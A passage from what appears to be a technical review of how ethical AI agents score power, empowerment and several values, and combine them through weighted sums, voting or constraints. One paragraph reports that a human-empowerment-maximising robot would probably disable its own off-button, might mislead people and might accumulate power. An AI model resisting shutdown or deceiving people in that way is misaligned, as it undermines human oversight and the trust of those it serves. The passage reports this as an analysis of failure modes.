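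Empowerment at the final step can also miss differences in how freely an agent moves. Suppose that from state A the agent can stay or visit a neighbouring state, but has to return immediately. From state B it can stay or visit a neighbouring state and remain there as long as it likes. Both A and B have an empowerment of 1 bit, because the agent has two possible final states from each for any n. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, Turner and colleagues' formulas give A a POWER of 0.59 and B 0.67. Counting whole trajectories instead of final states would also separate them, because over two steps the agent has three possible trajectories from A and four from B.

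To calculate empowerment, a designer needs to know the transition probabilities and decide which parts of the state count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) calls this choice the agent's sensor. A sensor that registers only money would ignore control over people. The standard algorithm for calculating empowerment has to search for the best distribution of actions at every state, and *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes it as too slow for a robot to use while operating.

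### The agent's power and other people's

All the scores so far measure the agent's own power. Designers worried about power-seeking want to keep that power low, and some also want the people around the agent to have a lot of power. The same formulas can measure a person's power if the person's actions or goals replace the agent's.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a coding assistant. Channel capacity is hard to calculate for long texts, so they used predictability as a stand-in. A programmer typing boilerplate has little empowerment, because the next line is easy to guess. They trained the assistant on human-written programs to supply the longest continuation to which a language model assigned a high enough probability, then stop, so that the programmer takes over where there is a real decision to make. In a study, 18 participants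 preferred this assistant to a baseline 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. That is good evidence for the stopping rule but weaker evidence for empowerment as an objective, because the training never computes a channel capacity.

A robot that maximises human empowerment may give people influence they have no use for. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that chooses between two settings for a human who has one of four goals. In the first, the robot blocks every move towards the goals, but at each of three steps the human can flip one of seven switches or do nothing. The switches don't affect any goal, but they make 8³ = 512 trajectories possible, or 9 bits. In the second, the switches do nothing and the moves work, which allows only 13 trajectories,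 or 3.70 bits. The robot therefore chooses the first setting, although the human can't achieve any goal there and could achieve any of the four in the second.

This example is contrived, but the measures also rank states differently in random environments. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 environments with 50 states each and compared empowerment with a score that rises with the human's ability to achieve goals. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 means an identical order. Agreement could easily be lower in real settings, because in these environments every outcome was a possible goal and all influence was useful.

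Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count achievable goals directly. For a person h and a possible goal g, let V_h(s, g) be the probability that h would reach g from state s if h were trying to. The person's power, in bits, is

W_h(s) = log₂ Σ_g V_h(s, g)^ζ

Someone who can choose among k goals and be sure of reaching the chosen one has log₂ k bits of power. Heitzig and Potham set the exponent ζ to 2, which favours reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes gives log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes that each have a probability of 1/2 if their toss is chosen, gives log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits. With ζ = 1, both choices would give 1 bit.

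One test of the measure used a small grid where a locked door stood between a human and the human's goal. The robot did not know the goal and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is a proof of concept with one robot and one simulated human, and it does not test the measure in settings where the possible goals are hard to list.

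Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar formula from axioms, such as that adding an unreachable goal should not change a person's power. They also show how it allows for human error. Suppose a robot offers a menu of k options, each leading to a different goal, and the person picks the intended one with probability

p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

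where a higher β means fewer mistakes. The person's power is log₂(k p^ζ), which is largest at k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). For β = 2 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about six options and gives 1.09 bits. Two options give 0.63 bits and twenty give 0.65. Empowerment would rise to 4.32 bits with twenty options and keep rising, because it takes no account of people choosing badly.

The same reasoning can lead a robot to check an order before carrying it out. Suppose a person makes a mistake 10% of the time and γ is 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, the discounted probability of getting the intended action is 0.89. Asking for one confirmation raises it to 0.96. Asking for a second lowers it slightly, because the person may make a mistake while confirming a correct order.

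Helping one person can disempower another, even when the assistant has no reason to harm anyone. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants in 400 random five-by-five grids that a user shared with a bystander. Compared with an assistant acting at random, assistants trained to raise the user's empowerment lowered the bystander's in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities. Assistants that inferred the user's goal and pursued it did so in 49% to 96%. The highest figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander in place. Training on the sum of both people's empowerment helped the bystander in 52% of the 106 layouts where an empowerment-maximising assistant had harmed them, and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward.

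A plain sum allows a large gain for one person to outweigh another's loss. The 2026 formula by Heitzig and Potham limits such trades:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ W_h(s))

With ξ = 1, two people who have 1 bit each give P = −log₂(1/2 + 1/2) = 0. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person's term alone is 1, so the sum exceeds 1 and P is negative, however much power the other gains. Empowering one person therefore cannot make up for the robot taking away the other's last choice between two options.

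To calculate any of this, the robot needs a model of the world, a list of possible goals and a model of how people act on each goal. Errors in any of them carry over into the score. Even with accurate models, Heitzig and Potham expect some behaviour people might object to. The robot would probably disable a button that destroys it, because its destruction would permanently end its help. It might mislead people about one another's intentions if false beliefs helped them achieve more. It might also gain more power than the people it serves, for example by doing research whose results only it can understand. The objective has no term for the robot's own power, so a designer who wants to limit this power would have to score it separately.

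## Combining scores for several values into one choice

An agent that has scored its options for several values still has to choose one. In the budget example, the expected returns for power and benevolence are (9, −4.5) if the agent seizes the money and (0, 9) if it shares it. Neither option is better for both values, so the agent needs an aggregation function, a rule that turns a list of scores into one number or ranking. Choosing that rule is itself a value judgement, as McKinlay and colleagues point out, because different rules can favour different values and different people.

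### Weighted sums

The simplest rule multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues apply it to their two car routes, for a traveller who gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The highway wins because it scores 0.8 higher on sustainability and only 0.3 lower on efficiency, which has twice the weight. Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, so (2, 1) gives the same ranking as (2/3, 1/3). Designers often make the weights add up to 1.

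Because the order of addition makes no difference, the agent can apply the weights at each step instead of to a trajectory's totals:

Σᵥ wᵥ Σₜ Rᵥ(sₜ, aₜ) = Σₜ Σᵥ wᵥ Rᵥ(sₜ, aₜ)

The inner sum on the right is a single reward, R(s, a) = Σᵥ wᵥ Rᵥ(s, a). The same holds for expected returns, as long as every value has the same discount factor. The agent can therefore use value iteration to solve an ordinary MDP with this reward.

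In the budget example, let w be the weight on power and 1 − w the weight on benevolence. The two policies then have these returns:

- Seize: 9w − 4.5(1 − w) = 13.5w − 4.5
- Share: 9(1 − w) = 9 − 9w

Seizing the budget scores higher than sharing it only if w is greater than 0.6. The step scores give the same threshold. At w = 0.6, each step scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.4 with a seized budget and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 with a shared budget.

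A weighted sum also fixes the rate of exchange between values, however large the amounts. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, give the example of a scale that scores an injury at −10 and a death at −100. Ten injuries are then exactly as bad as one death, which few people would accept. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum limits the value systems their agents can hold, but defend it as expressive enough for cases like the highway, where a big gain on a lesser value makes up for a small loss on a greater one.

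### What a weight means

Converting the travel times in the route example from hours to minutes changes the efficiency scores to −108 and −126. With the same weights, the city route now scores −218 and the highway −253.2, so the traveller takes the city route even though neither the roads nor the traveller's priorities have changed.

The weight of 2 made an hour of travel matter as much as two units of fuel cost. After the conversion, the same weight makes a minute matter that much. Dividing the weight by 60 would restore the original choice. For the city route to win, efficiency needs more than 2.67 times the weight of sustainability when times are in hours, but only more than 0.044 times when they are in minutes. "Efficiency is twice as important as sustainability" therefore has no definite meaning unless the units are stated.

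The same applies to scores that a designer makes up. If the designer of the budget agent doubled every benevolence score, the agent would choose seizing only when the weight on power exceeded 0.75, rather than 0.6.

Designers often try to avoid the problem by rescaling. One method gives the best available option a score of 1 for each value and the worst a score of 0. The city route then scores (1, 0) and the highway (0, 1), whatever the units. But with weights of 2 and 1, the city route is now chosen, because the rescaled scores no longer show that the routes differ more in fuel than in time. The rescaled scores also depend on which options are available, so adding a third, much slower route would shrink the gap in efficiency scores between the first two.

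Even when people agree on the units, they may disagree about the weights. *Unweighted ranking for value-based decision making with uncertainty* (López-García, Criado and Such, 2026) argues that fixing weights in advance biases the result. It treats the weights as variables and calculates the lowest and highest score each option can get. If the weight on efficiency can be anything from 0 to 1, the city route scores between −2.0 and −1.8 and the highway between −2.1 and −1.2. Because these ranges overlap, they don't show which route is better. If everyone agrees that the weight is between 0.5 and 0.7, the city route scores at most −1.86 and the highway at least −1.83, so the highway is better whatever the exact weight.

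### Pareto-efficient policies

An agent can rule out some policies without any weights. A policy with returns of (8, −5) for power and benevolence is worse on both than seizing the budget, which returns (9, −4.5), so no positive weights would select it. A policy is Pareto-efficient if no other policy does at least as well on every value and better on at least one. Seizing and sharing are both Pareto-efficient.

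Multi-objective reinforcement learning often works by finding the efficient policies, or a useful subset of them. It is fairly common in work on ethical agents. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, list 13 papers that use it. Somebody still has to choose which efficient policy to use. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, sort users into groups with similar priorities and give each group its own approximately efficient policy.

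A weighted sum cannot always select every efficient policy. Suppose an agent has three policies, with returns for power and benevolence of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). All three are efficient. With a weight of w on power and 1 − w on benevolence, their weighted sums are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of the first two sums is always 5 or more, so no weights select the third policy, even though it is the only one with a positive return for both values. If its returns were (6, 6) instead, any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

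A rule that maximises the smaller of the two scores does select (4, 4), because the smaller score is 4 for that policy and 0 for the others. This rule needs no weights, but it needs a common scale because it compares a power score directly with a benevolence score. An institution faces a similar choice when it combines the priorities of different people. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* describes a family of rules for doing this, ranging from maximum total utility to maximum fairness.

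The case for (4, 4) also depends on whether the agent may choose at random. Tossing a coin to choose between the first two policies returns (5, 5) on average, which beats (4, 4) on both values. Kolker and colleagues exclude random policies, partly because they think randomness is arguably unacceptable in an ethical decision. A person affected by a single run might agree, because it would return either (10, 0) or (0, 10).

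### Steps, trajectories and expected totals

A designer who replaces the weighted sum with a nonlinear rule, such as maximising the smaller score, has to say what the rule applies to. Suppose a task has two steps and the agent can follow one of three policies:

- *Steady* scores (4, 4) at each step.
- *Alternating* scores (10, 0) at the first step and (0, 10) at the second.
- *Gambling* tosses a coin at the start, then scores (12, 0) at both steps or (0, 12) at both.

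The agent could take the smaller score at each step and add up the results. It could total each value's scores over a trajectory, take the smaller total, and average the results over trajectories. Or it could average each value's totals over trajectories and take the smaller average.

| Policy | Smaller score at each step, added up | Smaller total in each trajectory, averaged | Smaller of the expected totals |
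|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Alternating | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Gambling | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Each version of the rule picks a different policy. A weighted sum with equal weights would give 8, 10 and 12 in every column.

Applying the rule at each step is the easiest to compute, because the smaller score can serve as an ordinary reward. But it gives no credit for serving different values at different times, which Schwartz says is how people usually manage conflicting values. Applying the rule to each trajectory's totals does give that credit, but the agent has to remember the totals so far. For example, an agent that has scored 10 for power and 0 for benevolence should pursue benevolence next, while one with the reverse totals should pursue power. The designer can add the running totals to the state, but this creates many more states.

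The Bellman equation no longer finds the best policy when the rule applies to expected totals. If the gambling agent's coin comes up for power, the agent ignores benevolence for the rest of the run, because runs in which the coin comes up the other way restore the balance. Its best action therefore depends on what it would have done in runs that did not happen, but the Bellman equation chooses each action using only what can follow from the current state. Expected totals make sense for a delivery company that runs the same robot thousands of times and cares about its overall record, while the totals within a single trajectory matter more for a patient whom a medical robot treats once.

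### Strict priority orders

A strict priority order, also called a lexicographic order, compares options on the most important value and uses the next value only to break ties. It requires a ranking of the values and of the options for each value, but no weights or common units. If efficiency comes first, the agent chooses the city route whether the times are in hours or minutes.

An option that saved one second would win even if it burned ten times as much fuel. Exact ties are rare when scores are precise, so the second value hardly ever affects the choice.

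Treating small differences as ties can make an agent's preferences circular. Suppose three routes take 10, 14 and 18 minutes, and each slower route uses less fuel. If the agent ignores time differences of less than five minutes, it prefers the 14-minute route to the 10-minute one and the 18-minute route to the 14-minute one. But it prefers the 10-minute route to the 18-minute one, so no route is best. Comparing each route only with the fastest avoids this problem. The 10- and 14-minute routes then count as tied, and the agent takes the 14-minute one to save fuel. But if roadworks close the 10-minute route, the agent switches from the 14-minute route to the 18-minute one, although neither has changed.

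Priority orders also give very small risks a lot of influence. Kolker and colleagues show this with a dilemma about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and may die before more arrives. He could take some from his neighbour Carla without permission, but she might then die without it. If Carla's welfare has strict priority, Hal must stay at home, because any risk to her is too much. If Hal's welfare has priority, any chance of saving him justifies putting her at risk. Kolker and colleagues therefore use a weaker order, in which several moral theories can share a rank, and they need another method to decide between those of equal rank.

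### Values that interact

A weighted sum treats each value's contribution as independent of the others. This can be a poor fit for Schwartz's circle, in which neighbouring values share motives and opposite values conflict. Adding scores for power and achievement, for example, may count nearly the same thing twice. The Choquet integral corrects for this by giving weights to sets of values as well as single values. Alcantud (2024) explains that it suits cases where the importance of several inputs together differs from the sum of their separate importances.

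The designer first specifies a capacity, μ, which gives every set of values a number from 0 for the empty set to 1 for all the values together. Adding a value to a set can never lower the number. To combine an option's scores, the agent sorts them from lowest to highest, x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₘ, and calculates

C = x₁ + (x₂ − x₁) μ(A₂) + … + (xₘ − xₘ₋₁) μ(Aₘ)

where Aᵢ is the set of values whose scores are in position i or higher. With two values, the lower score counts in full, and the amount by which the other exceeds it counts in proportion to that value's own capacity.

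Take the three policies with returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and give power and benevolence the same capacity:

| Capacity of each value alone | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

A capacity of 0 gives the rule that maximises the smaller score, and 0.5 gives an equally weighted sum. At 0.3 the two values reinforce each other, so a policy that serves both does better than one that excels at only one. At 0.8 they are largely redundant, and a high score on one is nearly as good as a high score on both. A designer might choose a high capacity for power and achievement and a low one for values that an agent should keep in balance.

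Karanik and colleagues use the Choquet integral with Schwartz's values in *On the relevance of value system structure for automated value-aligned decision-making* (2024). They illustrate it with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate with or betray each other. The example shows how to compute a decision's alignment, but a game with two actions is a limited test of whether the interactions between values match people's judgements.

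With ten values, the method requires the designer to choose a capacity for all but two of the 1,024 subsets. Considering only interactions between pairs of values reduces the number of free choices to 54, but a weighted sum needs only nine.

The Choquet integral is also more sensitive to units than a weighted sum. A designer who converts one score from hours to minutes can keep a weighted sum's ranking of the options by changing one weight. The Choquet integral sorts the scores, and the conversion can change which score is lower, so changing the capacity may not restore the original ranking. Because the integral is generally nonlinear, the designer also has to decide whether to apply it to steps, trajectories or expected totals.

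### Voting between moral theories

Sometimes the designer is unsure which moral theory is right, and the theories may have no common scale. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, give each theory i a credence Cᵢ, the probability that it is correct, and a function that scores actions and their immediate outcomes as a reward function would. A sum of the scores weighted by credence, the obvious way to combine them, gives a theory a million times too much influence if its scores are in "micro-utils" and another theory's are in "utils".

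Ecoffet and Lehman propose that a theory's influence should depend on its credence, not on the size of its scores. In their first method, *Nash voting*, they train a separate subagent to represent each theory. Every subagent has the same budget of votes for the whole run and can vote for or against each action at each step. The system multiplies each subagent's votes by its theory's credence, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Voting uses up the budget, so a subagent benefits from saving votes for decisions that matter more under its theory.

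The method was tested in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to hit several people and the agent can intervene by harming someone else. The utilitarian theory counts all harm, while the deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes. In the simplest version, the theory with the higher credence always won, even when far more was at stake under the other theory, because each theory's subagent spent its whole voting budget on the only decision. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row and did not know how many people the second one threatened, the subagents saved some votes, and the stakes began to affect the choice.

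Nash voting also failed to compromise. In another version, the agent had three options:

| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing, so that it hits X people | −X | 0 |

When X is greater than 2, diverting the trolley ranks second under both theories and is not very bad under either. Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never selected it, because the theory with the higher credence had enough voting power to secure its top-ranked option.

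The second method, *variance voting*, replaces strategic votes with rescaled scores. The agent takes the action with the highest total

Σᵢ Cᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − Q̄ᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the expected return, by theory i's scores, from doing a and then following the agent's compromise policy. Q̄ᵢ(s) is the average over the available actions, and σᵢ measures how much the theory's scores typically differ between actions. Dividing by σᵢ removes the units. If the three-option dilemma with X = 10 is the only decision the agent faces, this formula chooses to divert the trolley for any utilitarian credence between 0.23 and 0.88.

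The drawback of variance voting is that adding an option can change the result even if every theory scores it worst. Suppose utilitarianism and deontology have equal credence, and the agent can either do nothing or divert the trolley towards one person, which scores −1 under both theories. The trolley threatens 2 people half the time and 10 people the other half. With variance voting, the agent diverts the trolley only when it threatens 10 people. If the agent also has a "doomsday" button, which Ecoffet and Lehman score as −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology, the utilitarian scores vary so much more that the difference between 1 and 10 victims becomes very small after rescaling. The agent never presses the button, but it now lets the trolley hit all 10 people.

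A similar thing happens without the button if 100 people instead of 2 are in danger in the other half of the runs. The agent no longer saves the 10, because σᵢ averages over all the states the agent meets. Its decision in one emergency therefore depends on how bad its other emergencies usually are.

Ecoffet and Lehman connect these failures to Arrow's impossibility theorem. Ideally, a voting system would never choose an option when every voter prefers another, and adding an option nobody picks would never change the winner. The theorem implies that a deterministic system with both properties must let one voter decide everything. Variance voting has only the first property. Nash voting ignored the doomsday button in their experiment, and they suspect, but have not proved, that it has only the second.

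Both methods can also be hard to train. Nash voting often failed to reach a stable equilibrium. In variance voting, the spread σᵢ and the policy depend on each other. They converged in the experiments, but Ecoffet and Lehman constructed an MDP in which they never do. A weighted sum would avoid these problems if people could agree on a common scale for the theories. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest trying to infer such a scale from experts' judgements.

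### Choosing by argument

Kolker and colleagues give each moral theory a priority rank instead of adding the theories' scores together. Their *Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process* consists of these ranked theories, a fixed number of steps, and the states, actions and transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP. Not every theory has to use numbers. A rule against stealing, for example, can record only whether a policy has any chance of breaking the law.

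The agent first finds the Pareto-efficient policies. It then compares them by a method adapted from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who proposed judging a decision by imagining how it would look after each possible outcome. A theory gives grounds for regret about an outcome of one policy if two conditions hold:

- another policy could have led to an outcome that the theory considers better;
- the theory already favoured that other policy when the agent made its choice.

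Under the second condition, bad luck alone is not grounds for regret. If a company researches a drug that had an even chance of saving lives and the research fails, it has no reason to regret the attempt, but if it makes a beauty product instead, it has reason to regret missing the chance. Regret under one theory does not count if a theory with higher priority favours the policy that the agent chose. A policy's *non-acceptability* is the probability of a regrettable outcome, summed over the theories. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

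In a two-hour version of the insulin dilemma, Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each hour that he waits, so his probability of surviving both hours is 0.4² = 0.16. If he steals the insulin, the probability is 0.6 that both people live, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies and 0.1 that both die. If each death scores −10, the expected utility is −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting.

A utilitarian would therefore regret waiting if Hal died, which has a probability of 0.84, but would not regret stealing even if both people died, because stealing had the better expected outcome. If a rule against stealing has equal priority, however, every outcome of stealing is regrettable. Kolker and colleagues accordingly report a non-acceptability of 0.84 for waiting and 1.0 for stealing, so Hal should wait, although he should steal if there is no such rule.

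These figures count each regrettable outcome once per theory. The formula in the paper instead counts every argument against an outcome. Waiting has three possible outcomes, all lawful, so there would be three arguments against each outcome of stealing and the total would be 3.0. The choice is the same here, but in other cases it could depend on how finely the designer divides up the outcomes.

Kolker and colleagues also ran a longer version in ten-minute steps, with separate theories for Hal's and Carla's welfare:

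| Theories | Chosen policy | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, equal priority | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare first | Steal | 0 |
| Both equal, plus an equal rule against stealing | Steal | 0.237 |

This time, adding the rule did not stop Hal from stealing, probably because he often dies or gets caught before he can take anything, and those outcomes do not break the rule. Whether an agent obeys the law can thus depend on how likely its crimes are to succeed.

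The method needs no common scale because it uses only which outcomes and policies are better under each theory. For the same reason, it doesn't account for how much is at stake. If each death in the two-hour version were a thousand deaths, the figures would still be 0.84 and 1.0, and the agent would still obey the law.

The method also requires a lot of computation, because it compares the histories of every candidate policy, and the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The planner solved the longer version in less than a tenth of a second, but that version has only 286 combinations of state and time. Considering only the policies that some set of weights would select could save time, but it might discard the policy that the arguments support. Kolker and colleagues recommend their current algorithm for small problems that need closer ethical scrutiny.

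## Values as limits on which policies are allowed

A weighted sum lets an agent trade any value for another, so the agent will sacrifice benevolence whenever it gains enough power in return. Designers who find this unacceptable can take a value out of the sum and use it to decide which policies are allowed. The agent then picks the allowed policy that is best for its task.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, use a distinction from philosophy that helps explain how limits differ from per-value scores. "Good" and "bad" come in degrees and allow neutral cases, as the scores do. "Right" and "wrong" have no degrees or neutral cases, and a limit resembles them because a policy either passes or fails. Some of the designers whose work Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed treat ethics as a limit in this way, with no reward for ethical behaviour and at most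 a penalty for violations.

### Accepting or rejecting whole policies

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, give two reasons for keeping ethics out of the reward. A small change to a reward can change an agent's behaviour a lot, and adding moral scores to task scores requires a conversion between things that may have no common measure. Their agent instead solves the problem

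maximise V^π subject to ρ(π)

V^π is the expected return on the task, such as the negative of travel time. The moral principle ρ takes a complete policy and returns true or false. The designer stores the information ρ needs, such as a list of forbidden states, separately from the task model.

Svegliato and colleagues offer three principles, each a simplified version of an ethical theory:

- *Divine command theory*: the designer lists forbidden states, and the policy must have no chance of moving into any of them.
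- *Prima facie duties*: neglecting a duty incurs a penalty, and the policy's expected total penalty must not exceed a tolerance τ.
- *Virtue ethics*: the designer supplies trajectories of a moral exemplar, and the policy may take an action in a state only if an exemplar did so.

To find the best allowed policy, the planner uses the occupancy measure μ(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The task return is the sum of μ(s, a) R(s, a), and all three principles become linear constraints on μ. For example, μ(s, a) must be 0 for any action that could lead to a forbidden state. The planner can then solve the problem with standard linear programming.

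The type of limit affects which policies are allowed. Suppose the budget agent seeks power but has to keep its expected benevolence return at 0 or above. Seizing the budget returns 9 for power and −4.5 for benevolence, while sharing it returns 0 for power and 9 for benevolence, so the agent may not always seize it. But if the agent seizes the budget with probability 2/3 and shares it otherwise, its expected benevolence return is exactly 0 and its expected power return is 6. This is the best allowed policy, although the group loses its money two times out of three. If the designer forbids the seized state instead, the agent always shares.

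Limits can also lead an agent to choose a policy that no weighting of its values would. For example, an agent might have three policies, whose returns in power and benevolence are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If it must pick a single policy, and it maximises power while keeping benevolence at 4 or above, it chooses (4, 4). If it can choose between policies at random, it can mix the other two for an average return of (6, 4).

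The principles and their linear versions don't quite match. The original rule about forbidden states covers every state in the model, even those the agent never reaches. Once the budget is seized it stays seized, so every action in that state leads to a forbidden state and no policy satisfies the rule. The linear version covers only states that the agent visits, so it allows sharing. The versions of duties also differ, because the original definition adds up penalties without discounting them, while μ discounts them. With γ = 0.9, a violation 20 steps away would use up only 12% as much of the tolerance as an immediate one.

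### A drive to the office

Svegliato and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that has to cross a city. The speed limits are 25 mph on city streets, 45 on county roads and 75 on highways. On each road the car encounters light pedestrian traffic with probability 0.8 and heavy traffic with probability 0.2. It then drives at the limit, 10 mph below it or 10 mph above it.

On one trip from home to the office, a car with no moral principle takes Gray Street, Service Road and Sunrise Highway, and always drives above the limit. Under divine command theory, the designer forbids speeding anywhere and also forbids driving at the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic. The car then takes the same route, but drives at the limit in light traffic and below it in heavy traffic. Ignoring acceleration time, these rules raise the expected time for a mile of city street from 1.7 to 2.7 minutes, and for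 a mile of highway from 0.71 to 0.82 minutes.

Svegliato and colleagues call the largest loss of expected task return from any state the *price of morality*. The table gives it as a percentage of the unrestricted car's return:

| Limit | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never above the speed limit | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Also below it in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
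| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Imitate cautious drivers | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Also avoid highways, the school and the college | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

Imitating cautious drivers slows the agent exactly as much as the stricter list of forbidden states does. The cautious drivers go at the speed limit in light traffic and below it in heavy traffic, which is the fastest driving the list allows. The ethical theory behind a limit on policies therefore matters less here than the behaviour the designer specifies.

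In a user study, seven experts in planning and robotics programmed the car to meet requirements on its speed. It could drive above the speed limit in light traffic, or at the limit in heavy traffic, at most once per trip on average. It could never drive above the limit in heavy traffic. Each expert did the task twice, once by changing the reward and once by defining duties and a tolerance. Defining duties and a tolerance took an average of 24 minutes, and every expert produced an optimal policy that met the requirements. Changing the reward took an average of 45 minutes, and most of the resulting policies were either too fast or needlessly slow.

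The study had only seven participants, and its requirements were easy to express as duties. A tolerance directly caps the expected number of violations on a trip, whereas a penalty in the reward applies to each violation separately. With a penalty, the car speeds on every road where the time saved outweighs it. The results might have been different if the requirement had been a trade-off, such as how much delay is acceptable for each pedestrian the car avoids startling.

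### Limits on the average and limits on each run

A car that speeds ten times on one trip and never on the next nine speeds once per trip on average. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, argue that this average is the wrong standard for ethics, because good conduct in one run does not undo the harm in another. They trained agents in Craftax, a survival game in which killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food, and compared several ways to discourage the killing.

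One method gives violations a fixed weight in the reward. Another caps their average number by raising the penalty whenever the recent average is over budget and lowering it when the average is under. A third applies a limit to each run, or episode. If an agent finishes an episode with game score R and v violations, and its budget is k violations, its utility is

u = σ(12(k + 0.5 − v)) R − v

where σ is a function that rises steeply from 0 to 1. With a budget of one, an agent that commits one violation keeps 99.8% of its score, but an agent that commits two keeps only 0.2%.

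The methods were indistinguishable in average score and average violations but differed in the worst tenth of episodes. Among agents with similar average scores, those trained with fixed weights committed 2.20 violations in these episodes, compared with 1.14 for those with a capped average and 1.04 for those with a limit on each episode. The agents with the per-episode limit could see their running totals, but giving the same information to agents with fixed weights did not reproduce the result.

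This is a good reason to prefer either type of limit to a fixed weight. The case for limiting each episode rather than the average is weaker, because the gap between 1.14 and 1.04 is small and the researchers trained only three agents per setting. The per-episode limit also doesn't guarantee compliance, since the agent's actions and the game are both partly random.

### Other people's welfare as a limit

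The principles for the car protect pedestrians without modelling them. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, have the designer list the *moral community*, which is everyone whose welfare the agent must consider. The designer models each member i with a set of states and a function V_i that gives i's welfare in each state. Nashed and colleagues propose three principles that use these models:

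- *Golden Rule*: no action may lower any member's expected welfare by more than τ.
- *Act utilitarianism*: the total expected welfare after each action must be within τ of the highest total available.
- *Veil of ignorance*: the agent's expected return must be within τ of the welfare of any member whose situation differs only in certain "veiled" features, such as who has the right of way.

In their example, two lanes of traffic merge into one, and a car with the right of way can either let another car in or continue. Each driver loses 1 point per time step until they are through. With no moral principle, the car always continues. The table shows which values of τ lead to each type of policy:

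| Principle | No policy is allowed | Always lets others in | Depends on the state | Always continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | never | below 1.80 | 1.80 to 3.80 | 3.80 and above |
| Golden Rule | never | never | below 0.48 | 0.48 and above |
| Golden Rule, with an added risk of accidents | below 0.50 | never | never | 0.50 and above |
| Veil of ignorance over the right of way | below 1.69 | never | never | 1.69 and above |

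The tolerance matters at least as much as the theory. At τ = 4, the car can behave as it would with no ethical constraints, whichever principle is used. Raising the tolerance doesn't always lower the price of morality, even when it changes the policy, so designers may find it hard to predict the effect of a given tolerance.

The Golden Rule and act utilitarianism also depend on a model of how the agent's actions affect other people. When Nashed and colleagues replaced this model with one in which every effect was equally likely, both principles let the car always continue, whatever the tolerance. The model now predicted the same effects on other drivers for every action, so the limits ruled nothing out. A designer with a poor model could easily miss this problem, because the planner still returns a policy that formally complies.

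Morgan and Wyner's review describes the value function in Nashed and colleagues' paper as ascribing a reward expected for reaching a state. The paper uses "value function" for V^π, the expected return on the task. The review's description is closer to the paper's definition of R, the expected immediate reward for reaching a state. Both functions concern how soon the car gets through the merge and not moral value, which is judged in ρ.

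V_i comes closest to a per-value score function because it measures somebody's welfare. But in the lane-merging example, it is also an expected return. Nashed and colleagues assume that the other drivers have the same goal as the car, and take V_i from the solution for a car with no moral principle.

### A weight large enough to act as a limit

Planning with constraints requires control over how the agent plans or learns, but a designer who builds a training environment for other people's agents may control only the reward. Such a designer can use *ethical embedding*, a way to choose a weighted sum that has the same effect as a limit.

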